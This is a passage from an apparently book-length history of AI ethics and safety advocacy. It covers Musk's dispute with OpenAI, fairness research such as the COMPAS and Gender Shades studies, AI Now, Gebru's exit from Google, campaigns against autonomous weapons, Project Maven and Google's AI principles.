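Musk announced that he would appeal and accused the judge of giving "a free license to loot charities". Several headlines then reported that he had appealed, but he had not yet filed. A party normally cannot appeal until the whole case is over, and parts of this one are still undecided, including antitrust claims by Musk and xAI and OpenAI's counterclaims. On 19 May Musk asked the judge to enter a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. Mondaq reported after 10 August that she had not done so and that he had not filed a notice of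 appeal. In late November Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) still reported only that he had said he would appeal. xAI's appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, is part of a separate lawsuit about trade secrets.

An appeal would be difficult. Shubha Ghosh of Syracuse University College of Law said that courts of appeal rarely reopen such findings, because the deadlines are usually clear rules. Shari Diamond, a law professor at Northwestern University, told Bloomberg Law (2026) that an advisory verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court, so the appeal judges would review Gonzalez Rogers's decision. Even if Musk won, they would most likely send the case back to decide the questions the jury skipped. In July Gonzalez Rogers appointed a retired judge to mediate, so the parties might settle before any court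 decides those questions.

### Sincere, mixed or a recruiting device

The trial settled little about whether the founders meant what they said about safety. Gonzalez Rogers made it clear early on that she did not want a debate over the dangers of AI, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk*. The lawyers argued about promises, money and control. The emails and diaries are still useful, but they can be read in more than one way.

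The best evidence that the founders were sincere is that some of them expressed their fears before they had a laboratory to promote. Legg wrote about dangerous superintelligence two years before DeepMind existed, and Altman called it the greatest threat to humanity before he proposed a laboratory. In private messages, which are harder to dismiss than blog posts, OpenAI's founders also took it for granted that AGI was possible and dangerous. Musk gave OpenAI tens of millions of dollars and received no shares in return.

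Critics who think the mission was a recruiting device can cite Sutskever's remark about openness and recruitment, and Musk's wish for an impressive number. They can also cite Wojciech Zaremba, one of the first researchers, who told *Wired* that he had turned down offers of two or three times his market value to join. The mission helped the nonprofit compete with Google for people it could not outbid, but it also offered high pay. Its 2016 tax return listed Sutskever's pay at more than $1.9 million.

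Sutskever's email is weaker evidence for this reading than it looks. He was willing to mislead recruits by letting them believe that OpenAI would always share its science, but his reason for sharing less later was that an unscrupulous group might use the science to build an unsafe AI. He was candid about safety even though he was evasive about openness, and OpenAI's critics often treat the two as the same promise.

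The documents best fit the view that the founders had mixed motives, though the mixture differed from one founder to another and changed over time. Musk feared an AGI dictatorship and asked for the kind of control that could have produced one. Brockman helped write the email warning him of this, around the time that Brockman himself was wondering how to become a billionaire. Altman's proposal of May 2015 already combined a nonprofit with start-up pay. The founders could have sincerely believed that AGI might kill everyone while also believing, in their own interest, that they were the right people to build it.

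Even if OpenAI's founders were sincere in 2015, that would not guarantee caution ten years later, and the argument for building AGI first depends on that later caution. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". At the trial, two former directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, described concerns about Altman's truthfulness. OpenAI disputes such accounts, and Leike, Toner and McCauley had all lost arguments inside the company, but OpenAI had also appointed them to keep it careful.

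By 2021, seven of OpenAI's leaders had left to found Anthropic. They still believed that careful people should build advanced AI, and they gave much the same reasons that Altman had given Musk, but they were now worried about OpenAI as well as Google.

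## AI Now and the institutes that studied harm already being done

Kate Crawford, Meredith Whittaker, danah boyd and Joy Buolamwini thought the urgent problem was how companies and governments already used AI on people. A job applicant or a defendant usually could not see how the software had judged them or refuse to be judged by it. These researchers treated this as a problem of power as much as of engineering. *AI Now Report 2018* (Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues, 2018) gives an extreme example, in which US Immigration and Customs Enforcement changed its risk-assessment program for immigrants in custody so that it recommended detention for every one of them. Better engineering would not have helped the detainees, because the software did what the agency wanted.

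### Data & Society and the fairness workshops

boyd, a researcher at Microsoft who spells her name without capitals, had studied how teenagers use social media. Writers date her institute, Data & Society, to either 2013 or 2014, and both dates have a basis. According to Data & Society's *Statement on Organizational Independence and Gift Acceptance* (2023), it began in 2013 with a gift from Microsoft, which made its last grant in 2017. It opened in New York in 2014 with 12 fellows and a borrowed meeting room, and had a team of 50 by 2020.

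Most of Data & Society's work was social science. Alex Rosenblat, for example, studied Uber drivers for her book *Uberland* (2018). Uber treated the drivers as independent, but its app set their fares and steered their hours, which she called "algorithmic management". Janet Haven, the institute's executive director, wrote in its annual report that "ultimately, our work is about power".

Computer scientists came to the subject separately. On 12 December 2014 Moritz Hardt and Solon Barocas held a one-day workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency at the main machine-learning conference, in Montreal. Their abstract, *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, cited a White House review of big data that had warned that automated decisions could discriminate even when nobody intended it. They asked how a program could stay accurate without discriminating, how to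 define fairness formally, and how to test whether an existing program complied with a policy.

Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who was writing *Weapons of Math Destruction*, spoke on the closing panel. In *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014), a post on her blog mathbabe, she recalled that nobody else seemed to be working on these questions when she left her job in 2011 to study them. At the workshop, Michael Tschantz described an experiment in which he and Anupam Datta created fake web users who differed only in their stated sex. Google showed the "men" far more ads for coaching towards jobs paying over $200,000. The researchers could not tell whether Google or the advertisers had caused the difference, and O'Neil wondered whether a result that might change within the hour could count as a finding.

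Sorelle Friedler explained that deleting race from a program that sorts CVs does not stop it discriminating, because other details, such as an applicant's postcode, carry much of the same information. She and two colleagues proposed ranking applicants within their own group and then comparing the rankings. O'Neil pointed out that this was essentially affirmative action, and said she supported it. Opponents of affirmative action would have had reason to reject the method even if its mathematics were sound.

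### The COMPAS risk score

The same difficulty soon arose in a dispute about criminal courts. In May 2016 Julia Angwin and three colleagues at ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, published "Machine Bias", an investigation of COMPAS, a program that scored defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they were to reoffend. Judges in several American states saw the scores when they set bail or passed sentence. Northpointe, which sold the program, kept the formula secret. The program's questionnaire did not ask about race, but it asked whether a defendant's parents had been to prison and how many of the defendant's friends used illegal drugs.

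Angwin and her colleagues obtained the scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and checked police and jail records to see who was arrested again within two years. They counted a medium or high score (5 or above) as a prediction of reoffending.

| Outcome | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested within two years | 51% | 39% |
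| Medium or high score, among people not rearrested | 45% | 23% |
| Low score, among people who were rearrested | 28% | 48% |
| Rearrested, among people with a medium or high score | 63% | 59% |

The journalists concluded that the program was biased against black defendants, because those who were not rearrested were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have received a medium or high score. Northpointe replied in July that the journalists had used the wrong test. It argued that a judge needs to know what a given score implies about the person in court, and that a medium or high score meant roughly the same chance of rearrest for defendants of either race.

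Both sides had their figures right. Later that year the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova proved that a score cannot generally pass both tests if one group has a higher rearrest rate than the other, and Jon Kleinberg and two colleagues independently proved a similar result. Chouldechova's proof starts from an identity:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

For any group, p is the share who are rearrested. FPR is the share of non-rearrested people the score flags, FNR is the share of rearrested people it misses, and PPV is the share of flagged people who are rearrested. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different p, their FPR must differ.

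Suppose there are 100 people in each of two groups, and 50 of the first group and 20 of the second will be rearrested. The score flags 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second, and 60% of those flagged in each group are rearrested. It also misses 40% of the future rearrests in each group. But it wrongly flags 20 of the 50 people in the first group who won't be rearrested (40%), and only 8 of the 80 in the second (10%).

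So the mathematics could not settle whether COMPAS was fair. Somebody had to decide which mattered more: that a given score meant the same likelihood of reoffending for black and white defendants, or that black and white defendants who would not reoffend were equally likely to be rated high risk. Both tests also used arrest records to measure reoffending. If the police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference in rearrest rates reflects policing.

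In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of Dartmouth College found that the predictions of Northpointe's COMPAS were right about 65% of the time, and that a simple formula using only a person's age and number of past convictions did about as well. Courts already had both facts on file, yet they had accepted a product whose workings were secret. Eric Loomis, a defendant in Wisconsin, had argued that this secrecy violated his right to due process. In July 2016 the state's supreme court ruled against him but required that judges receive a written warning about the score's limits.

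### The Algorithmic Justice League and "Gender Shades"

The workshops grew into a conference, which first met at New York University's law school on 23 and 24 February 2018. Its announcement, FAT* (2018), gave an expected attendance of over 450 and listed 17 peer-reviewed papers, with speakers from law, government studies and computer science. Google and Facebook were among the funders, and some participants later regretted taking their money. The conference became part of the Association for Computing Machinery, computing's main professional body, in 2019 and changed its name to FAccT after the 2020 meeting, as an attendee noted in *Critiquing and rethinking at ACM FAT 2020* (2020).

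Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru presented the best-known paper of that first conference, "Gender Shades". Buolamwini was a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab when she found that face-detection software did not register her face until she put on a white mask. She is black, and lighter-skinned colleagues did not have this problem. She founded the Algorithmic Justice League in 2016 to expose failures like this through research and art. Belfield dates the founding to November, the month she told the story in a public talk.

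In "Gender Shades", Buolamwini and Gebru tested three companies' programs that guess from a photograph whether someone is a man or a woman. Two existing collections of test photographs were about 80% and 86% lighter-skinned people, so a program could do badly on darker-skinned people and still get a high average. They assembled official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and had a dermatologist help classify skin types. They reported errors separately for each combination of skin type and sex. In 2018 Buolamwini repeated the test with Deborah Raji and added two companies.

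| Company | Errors for lighter-skinned men, 2017 | Errors for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Errors for darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | not tested | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | not tested | 22.5% |

The three companies in the original study released better versions within about a year. Amazon and Kairos, whose products Buolamwini and Gebru had not tested, made errors at close to the three companies' original rates. The comparison suggests that publishing results by name led the companies to improve, though the two groups also differed in other ways. Amazon objected that guessing someone's sex is a different task from recognising who they are, and that the researchers had not tested its latest version.

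Amazon was right that the tasks differ, and the police mainly want to identify people. In December 2019, however, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a test of 189 recognition programs. Many wrongly matched photographs of two different people 10 to 100 times more often when the people were Asian or African American than when they were white. The worst programs were much worse than the best, so the bias was not inevitable.

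Buolamwini was also concerned about accurate face recognition, because a program that recognises black faces reliably makes it easier to watch black people. In June 2020, within weeks of the police killing of George Floyd, IBM said it would stop selling general-purpose face recognition, Amazon suspended police use of its program for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell such software to American police until a federal law governed it. The protests over Floyd's death were probably the immediate cause, but the audits had already given the companies a reason to worry about face recognition in particular.

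### Three books

O'Neil worked at a hedge fund before she began writing about harmful models. *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016) describes opaque, large-scale scoring systems that damage people's lives. One of her examples is Sarah Wysocki, a teacher whom the Washington, D.C., school district fired in 2011 along with 205 others after a formula rated them poorly. Wysocki's principal and her pupils' parents thought highly of her. She suspected that teachers at the previous school had inflated her pupils' test scores, so that they appeared to learn little in her class, but she had no way to make anyone check.

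O'Neil contrasts such formulas with baseball statistics. Anyone can look up a player's record, and teams correct their predictions after every game. The school district never learned whether it had fired good teachers, so its formula could not improve. She wanted outside audits and stronger versions of existing laws, such as those that let people see and correct their credit reports. The Texas teachers mentioned in Crawford and Whittaker's *AI Now 2017 Symposium* (2017) had some success with a similar legal argument. In May 2017 a federal judge ruled that they could challenge a secret performance formula on due process grounds.

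A defender of such models can answer that people are opaque and biased too, and that replacing a model with a principal or a judge might be worse. Jon Kleinberg and four co-authors estimated from New York City bail records that a well-designed program could have cut crime by defendants awaiting trial by up to a quarter without jailing more people, while reducing the share of jail inmates who were black or Hispanic. This was a simulation, and judges do not always follow a program's advice, but it is still a good reason to compare a model with the people it would replace, which O'Neil could have done more often.

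Safiya Umoja Noble, an information scientist, wrote *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018) about search engines. In 2011 she searched Google for "black girls" and found pornography at the top of the results. She argued that because Google earns its money from advertising, advertisers and people skilled at manipulating search rankings help decide what appears, while users trust the results much as they would trust a library. Noble also discusses Dylann Roof, who murdered nine black churchgoers in Charleston in 2015. He wrote that his views had changed after he searched for "black on white crime" and found a white supremacist site. Noble wanted regulation and a publicly funded alternative to commercial search.

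Noble searched Google for "black girls", and by the following year the company had changed the results. She took this as proof that it could intervene when it chose to, whatever it said about neutral algorithms. Her evidence is largely individual searches and close readings of them. It shows that Google produced degrading results and could remove them, but it does not measure how common they were. O'Neil's 2014 worry about findings that vanish also applies here.

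In *Automating Inequality* (2018) the political scientist Virginia Eubanks investigated three American systems for managing poor people. One was in Indiana, which hired IBM and other companies in 2006 to automate its welfare applications. Over the next three years the state denied more than a million applications, 54% more than in the previous three years, often because it treated a missing document or a missed call as "failure to cooperate". Omega Young missed an appointment because she was in hospital with cancer, and the state cut off her medical cover. She won her appeal the day after she died. Indiana cancelled the contract in 2009.

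Eubanks's other cases are a system in Los Angeles that ranks homeless people for housing and one in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that predicts which children are at risk of neglect. The Allegheny program relied on public records, which held much more about families that used public clinics and benefits than about families that paid for private therapy, so it treated being poor as a sign of being a bad parent. Eubanks calls these systems a "digital poorhouse" because she thinks they continue an old American habit of investigating the poor before helping them.

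Researchers disagreed about the Allegheny program. A study by Chouldechova and colleagues, some of whom had helped build the program, shared the best-paper honours at the 2018 conference, and the organisers praised the study for combining statistics with social context. County officials pointed out that they owned the program, had published how it worked, and left the decision to the people who answered the calls. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University later found that those workers overruled about a third of the program's recommendations and so narrowed the gap between black and white families. This finding supports the officials' case for keeping people in charge, and also Eubanks's suspicion of what the program would have done on its own.

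### AI Now

In 2016 the Obama White House held a series of workshops on the future of AI. Kate Crawford, then at Microsoft, and Meredith Whittaker, who had founded a research group at Google, co-chaired the one in New York on 7 July. The name "AI Now" came from this event and reflected its focus on the next five to ten years. According to the AI Now Institute's *2016 Symposium*, 100 experts spent a day privately discussing inequality, labour, ethics and healthcare, then joined a free public programme. Crawford told the audience that the questions were who would benefit from these systems, who would decide how they worked and who would face the risks, according to NYU Law's *NYU's Information Law Institute and White House jointly present symposium on implications* (2016).

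Jason Furman, the president's chief economic adviser, spoke on labour. In *Is This Time Different?*, Furman (2016) said he worried that AI would be like earlier technologies, because recent decades of technical progress had brought greater inequality and a falling share of people in work. This worried him more than the question most people asked, which was whether AI would differ from earlier technologies by destroying more jobs than it created.

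That October Crawford and Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, published "There is a blind spot in AI research" in *Nature*. They thought that fears about the distant future were distracting researchers from systems already in use, a charge that critics of the extinction warnings have repeated since. They also argued that none of the usual ways of dealing with present systems revealed what a system did to all the people it affected. Companies checked that they complied with the law, designers tried to build in values such as privacy, and philosophers asked whom a self-driving car should hit.

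Crawford and Calo called for a "social-systems analysis" that would follow a system from conception and design through use to regulation, with help from lawyers, sociologists and anthropologists as well as engineers. In Pittsburgh, for example, researchers trained a program on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were in danger, and it learned that those with asthma seldom died. This was because hospitals sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, but a doctor who relied on the program might have sent them home. The doctors involved could notice the mistake only because they knew how the hospital worked, and the researchers did not use the program on patients.

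The article named the disciplines to consult but gave no procedure for combining them. AI Now published one in April 2018, called "algorithmic impact assessment". A public agency would disclose every automated system it used or planned to buy, assess each system's likely effects on fairness, and let outside researchers examine it. People could object before the agency put a system into use. The idea came from environmental law, which requires similar assessments before some construction projects.

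Crawford and Whittaker announced the institute at their second symposium, at the MIT Media Lab in July 2017, with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) as its first partner. They said the Trump White House had stopped working on AI policy. They also showed a map predicting white-collar crime, on which Boston's financial district appeared as a high-crime area. Police programs that predict crime usually rely on records of street crime, so they send officers to poorer districts. The institute opened at New York University on 15 November 2017 with support from six of the university's schools, as NYU Tandon's *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches* reports.

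From 2017, AI Now's annual reports opened with a list of recommendations that grew more severe each year. In the *AI Now 2017 Report*, Campolo, Sanfilippo and colleagues (2017) wanted the agencies responsible for criminal justice, healthcare, welfare and education to stop using "black box" systems that outsiders could not test. They also asked companies to test products for bias before release and monitor them afterwards. A year later, Whittaker and colleagues asked vendors selling software to governments to waive trade secrecy, the protection that had defeated Eric Loomis. They also wanted protection for employees who refused to work on a project or reported wrongdoing.

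Whittaker and colleagues preferred to give more power to existing regulators, such as those for aviation and road safety, rather than create a national AI safety body. They reasoned that hospitals and courts have their own histories and hazards, and that a general body would not know enough about any one field. This approach suits systems with a specific job better than it suits chatbots, which people use for medical questions, homework and legal advice.

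The *AI Now 2019 Report* (Crawford, Dobbe et al., 2019), published in December, made 12 recommendations. It asked regulators to ban the use of emotion recognition, software that is supposed to read feelings or personality from a face, in decisions such as hiring and insurance, because it has no sound scientific basis. It also called on governments and businesses to stop using face recognition in sensitive settings until it was adequately regulated. New topics included AI's effect on the climate and the right of warehouse workers and drivers to contest targets that software sets for them.

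### Turning criticism into requirements

Engineers often object that they cannot build anything from such criticism. Campolo and colleagues wrote that bias is "long term and structural" and warned against seeking a one-time technical fix. A programmer who must release a loan-scoring system next month may accept this and still not know what to change. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had attracted machine-learning researchers largely because it gave them tasks they could start at once.

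Critics did produce some requirements. "Gender Shades" reported errors for each group separately, a method anyone can repeat. Gebru and several colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet explaining who collected it, how and why. Margaret Mitchell, Gebru and others proposed "model cards", short documents that state what a program is for and how well it works for different people. The AI Now Institute recommended both as templates in its 2019 report. AI companies now commonly publish model cards or something similar, though they choose what goes into them.

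"Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems", a 2019 paper by Andrew Selbst, boyd, Friedler and two co-authors, gave the more important answer. It argued that fairness depends on how people use a program as well as on the program itself, so an engineer can't establish fairness by testing the program alone. A risk score may treat two groups equally and still produce unequal sentences if judges follow it for some defendants and overrule it for others. Evidence from Kentucky, where a 2011 law made judges consider risk scores before setting bail, supports this argument. Megan Stevenson, a legal scholar and economist, found that judges in mostly white rural counties responded more to the change than judges elsewhere, which widened the statewide gap between white and black defendants.

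Selbst and his co-authors added that sometimes the right decision is not to build the system. This answers the objection well where a ban is possible, since a company needs no formula to obey a ban on emotion recognition in hiring. It helps a bank less, because a bank has to lend to some people and refuse others, and so must set a threshold with or without software. Chouldechova's result means the bank cannot satisfy every reasonable idea of fairness at once. Somebody outside the engineering team can choose which ideas to satisfy, but must state that choice precisely enough for a program to follow.

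### Timnit Gebru's departure from Google

Gebru joined Google in 2018 and led its Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. In 2020 they wrote a paper with the linguist Emily Bender and others on large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text to predict the next word. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" warned that training these models used a great deal of energy, that nobody could properly document the text they learned from, which contained plenty of abuse and prejudice, and that readers would mistake fluent text for a sign of understanding. Google was already using language models in its search engine.

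In November 2020 a manager told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names from it. She replied with conditions, including that Google tell her who had reviewed the paper, and said that if Google did not meet them she would agree on a date to leave. On 2 December, while she was on holiday, Google wrote that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. It also objected to an email in which she had told colleagues to stop working on the company's diversity documents because they achieved nothing. Gebru said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her.

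Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, said the paper did not meet the company's standard because it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Reviewers often make criticisms like this, and a revision usually resolves them. The conference that had grown out of the Montreal workshop accepted the paper after its own review. More than 2,000 Google employees and several thousand outsiders signed a letter of protest. In February 2021 Google also dismissed Mitchell, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company. The conference suspended Google's sponsorship soon afterwards.

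Whittaker had left Google in 2019 after helping organise employee protests, including the one against its work for the Pentagon. She said managers had told her to give up her work at AI Now. In 2018 she and colleagues had recommended protection for dissenting employees, but neither she nor Gebru had been able to rely on it. In December 2021 Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, which is funded by foundations.

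AI Now also became less dependent on companies, and it now accepts no corporate donations. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, invited its leaders to advise on AI, and in mid-2022 the institute became independent of New York University. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West run it, and Whittaker, who became president of the messaging service Signal in 2022, is its chief adviser. Its staff include a chief AI scientist and a national security fellow. It is now mainly a policy organisation, concerned with commercial surveillance and the concentration of the industry in a few companies. In autumn 2025 Kak spoke at the United Nations General Assembly, a colleague testified to Philadelphia's city council, and the institute commented on the remedies in the US government's competition case against Google.

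## Letters against autonomous weapons, employee protest and company principles

In July 2018 Meredith Whittaker of AI Now and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind both signed a pledge to have no part in weapons that choose and kill people on their own. They agreed on little else, but both thought that people who build AI should set public limits on their work without waiting for a law. Researchers signed letters and refused to work with particular institutions, employees protested against their company's contracts, and companies published principles. Few outsiders could enforce these commitments, so they lasted only while the people who made them had a reason to keep them.

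### The letters of 2015 and 2017

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, began pressing for a ban on autonomous weapons in early 2013. Late that year, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN treaty that restricts landmines and blinding lasers, agreed to discuss the subject. Belfield credits AI researchers with helping to get autonomous weapons onto the agenda.

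Stuart Russell had the idea of a letter from AI researchers against autonomous weapons, according to the Boston broadcaster GBH (2015). The Future of Life Institute (FLI) organised it, and Russell and Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, announced it on 28 July 2015 at a conference in Buenos Aires. A day later, *Open letter on AI weapons* (Tegmark, 2015) reported that over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and more than 11,000 other people had signed. By 2020 about 4,500 researchers had signed. The total of 34,378 on FLI's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) also includes signatories who were not researchers.

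The signatories were concerned with weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, such as an armed quadcopter that hunts for people matching a description. They excluded cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones. Their main argument was that autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, don't need expensive materials that are hard to get, so once one major power built them, others would follow, and they would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", cheap enough for terrorists and dictators to buy. The signatories admitted that sending machines instead of soldiers saves the owner's soldiers, but thought this would make governments readier to go to war. They wanted a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". They also feared that colleagues who built such weapons would turn the public against AI in general.

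Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, had argued for years that a machine without fear or anger might obey the laws of war better than a frightened soldier. Other critics doubted that a ban could work. The low cost that makes autonomous weapons dangerous also makes them hard to police, because a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one may differ only in their software, which an inspector can't see from outside. Russell, Tegmark and Walsh replied that chemical weapons are cheap too, and that the treaty against them has still done a lot of good. This is a fair answer to the claim that bans on cheap weapons are pointless, but it doesn't solve the problem of inspecting software.

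The treaty's members set up a group of experts to continue the discussion, but cancelled its first meeting, due in August 2017, because a few countries had not paid their contributions. Walsh used the occasion to publish a second letter, this time from company founders. According to *IEEE Spectrum*, 116 founders from 26 countries signed it, including Elon Musk, Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Most of the others ran small robotics or software firms. *IEEE Spectrum* reported that they had urged the UN to ban the weapons, but the Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017) is milder. The founders asked governments to prevent an arms race and "find a way to protect us all from these dangers", without using the word "ban".

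The experts met in Geneva that November. The same month, FLI released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which swarms of tiny drones recognise and kill people. The organisers let campaigners screen it at the meeting, and FLI claims it has had over 100 million views.

Neither letter led to a treaty. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons decide by consensus, so a few governments that want to keep the weapons can block the rest. In December 2023 the UN General Assembly, which votes by majority, passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, but it only asked for a report. The letters did help make the weapons a regular subject of diplomacy.

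### The KAIST boycott and the 2018 pledge

In February 2018 KAIST, South Korea's leading research university, opened a centre for military AI with the arms company Hanwha Systems. The *Korea Times* reported that the centre would join a global competition to develop autonomous arms, and other reports mentioned unmanned submarines and armed quadcopters. Russell said in Discover's *Boycott Threat Terminated 'Killer Robot' Project* that Walsh and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots each wrote to KAIST's president. As far as Russell knew, the president had not replied after two weeks, and Walsh then proposed a boycott.

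Fifty-six researchers from 30 countries, among them Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed the *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST* (2018). They declared that they would not visit KAIST, host its staff or contribute to its research until Shin promised that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control. Shin gave that assurance within about a day of their announcing the boycott on 4 April, and they had ended it by 9 April (Conn, 2018, *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute*).

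*Discover*'s headline is too strong. Shin said KAIST had never intended to build such weapons, and nobody outside the university knows whether he changed a plan or was only correcting a newspaper report. The signatories had not asked him to close the centre and could not inspect it, but they did get a public promise that the university would be embarrassed to break. Crowder (2018), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, noted Arkin's objection that boycotting a whole university over one laboratory was "a bit extreme". Crowder thought Arkin might be right, but added that with so little happening at the UN, perhaps only extreme actions had a chance.

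In July Tegmark announced a pledge at another AI conference, in Stockholm. The earlier letters had asked governments to act, but the pledge's signatories promised that, until governments did, they would "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of lethal autonomous weapons. Conn (2018), in *About the LAWS Pledge*, counted over 160 organisations and 2,400 individuals at the launch, including all three founders of DeepMind and Jeff Dean of Google.

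By then, twenty-six countries supported some kind of ban, including China, which wanted to ban the use of such weapons but not their development. Organisations that signed the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* include DeepMind, University College London and many small companies, but not Amazon, Microsoft or OpenAI. Most signatories had no plans to make weapons, so the pledge required little of them. It was a more significant commitment for DeepMind, whose owner already worked for the Pentagon.

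### Project Maven

The Pentagon began Project Maven in April 2017 to bring machine learning into military work. The Pentagon's drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch, so the first task was to build software that could identify vehicles and other objects, in as many as 38 categories, and track people as they came and went. In March 2018 Conger and Cameron revealed Google's part in the project in *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*. Google employees had found out the week before through an internal mailing list.

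Google replied that it was only providing open-source tools for unclassified footage, that people reviewed whatever the software flagged, and that the work was "for non-offensive uses only". However, the Pentagon had reportedly used Maven against the Islamic State since December. Employees argued that once the military had the technology, Google could not control how it was used.

By 4 April more than 3,100 employees, including dozens of senior engineers, had signed a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (Shane and Wakabayashi, 2018, *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project*). They wanted him to cancel the contract and to "draft, publicize and enforce" a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology". They warned that the project would irreparably damage Google's reputation, according to The Washington Times (2018).

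In May about a dozen employees resigned in protest, according to a Gizmodo report cited by Fortune (2018). Then the *New York Times* obtained an email in which Fei-Fei Li, chief AI scientist at Google's cloud business, had told colleagues to avoid any mention of AI "at ALL COSTS" when announcing the contract. Other leaked emails suggested that Google's sales staff expected the work to grow from $15 million a year to as much as $250 million. On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran the cloud business, told employees that Google would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019.

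Pichai published Google's AI principles six days later. In Google's text, he called them "concrete standards" that would govern its research and business decisions. They contain seven objectives, such as avoiding unfair bias, and a list of four things that Google would not pursue:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweighed the risks
- weapons, or other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people or directly facilitate injury
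- surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms"
- technologies whose purpose contravened international law and human rights

The employees had asked for a promise about warfare technology, but Pichai's promise covered weapons. Maven, the project that caused the protest, might have complied with the new principles, since software that finds trucks in video is not a weapon and Google had always maintained that Maven was not for offensive use. Pichai also listed military work that would continue, including cybersecurity, training and recruitment. Greene (2018), in *Incorporating Google’s AI Principles into Google Cloud*, reassured customers that Google was still doing everything it could within the guidelines to support the armed forces.

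The principles had some effect at first. In October Google withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would comply with them. But journalists had revealed in August that Google was secretly developing Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, and employees had to organise another letter to oppose it. Two of them, quoted by Belfield, complained of "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". Google ended Dragonfly too.

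### Why Google gave way

Haydn Belfield explains these successes with two theories, one about experts and one about workers. Political scientists call a network of experts who share beliefs, standards of evidence and a policy aim an epistemic community. Such a network is most persuasive when the issue is new and uncertain, and when its members can reach decision-makers, have respected data, act early and are more united than their opponents. AI researchers met most of these conditions in 2018. They went to the same few conferences, and their work had become politically important before politicians understood it. But they lacked data on the harm from weapons that armies had not yet used.

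The other theory is about bargaining power, the ability to harm the other side if it refuses to agree. Google needed skilled people to keep its services running and could not easily replace them. People with little experience earned $300,000 to $500,000 a year in pay and shares. Estimates of how many people worldwide could do the work ranged from about 22,000 to 300,000, so the salaries are better evidence of scarcity than the counts. Google also sells to the public, so bad publicity hurts it more than it hurts a firm like Palantir, a data-analysis company with large institutional clients. Employees were also willing to leave. In a small British survey that Belfield cites, 16% of people working in AI had quit a job over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of technology workers in general. The employees' main weaknesses were that they had no union and that many had signed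 confidentiality agreements.

This account fits the difference between the cases. KAIST and Google depended on researchers who could withhold their cooperation, while the governments that blocked a treaty did not. Belfield goes further and suggests treating AI employees as "veto players", whose agreement the government needs before companies will work on autonomous weapons. Maven is evidence against this, because a veto by one company's staff delays a project only if no other company can do it. Google's employees stopped Google, but the Pentagon carried on with other contractors, and Palantir, which Belfield had used as his contrast, reportedly took over much of the work.

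Writing in 2020, Belfield expected the researchers' advantages to shrink, though he left the outcome open. Universities were training more researchers, and a larger group that had not met at the same small conferences might be less united. The subject could also become more partisan.

### The pledge withdrawn

Google returned to military work gradually. In December 2022 it won a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, shared with Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. In April 2024 it dismissed about 50 employees, by the protesters' count, after sit-ins against its cloud contract with the Israeli government.

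On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list of things it would not pursue, including its promises on weapons and surveillance. Fortune (2025) reported that a spokesperson, asked about the change, referred reporters to a blog post by Hassabis and James Manyika, a Google vice-president, that did not mention it. Hassabis and Manyika wrote that democracies should lead in AI development. In a letter to the company published by Senator Markey's office, the writers objected that the post offered only vague language about pursuing AI "responsibly". Hassabis's own 2018 pledge covered only lethal autonomous weapons, so he had not broken it, but he was now defending the removal of a broader promise. DeepMind's founders had once said that a ban on military use was a condition of selling to Google.

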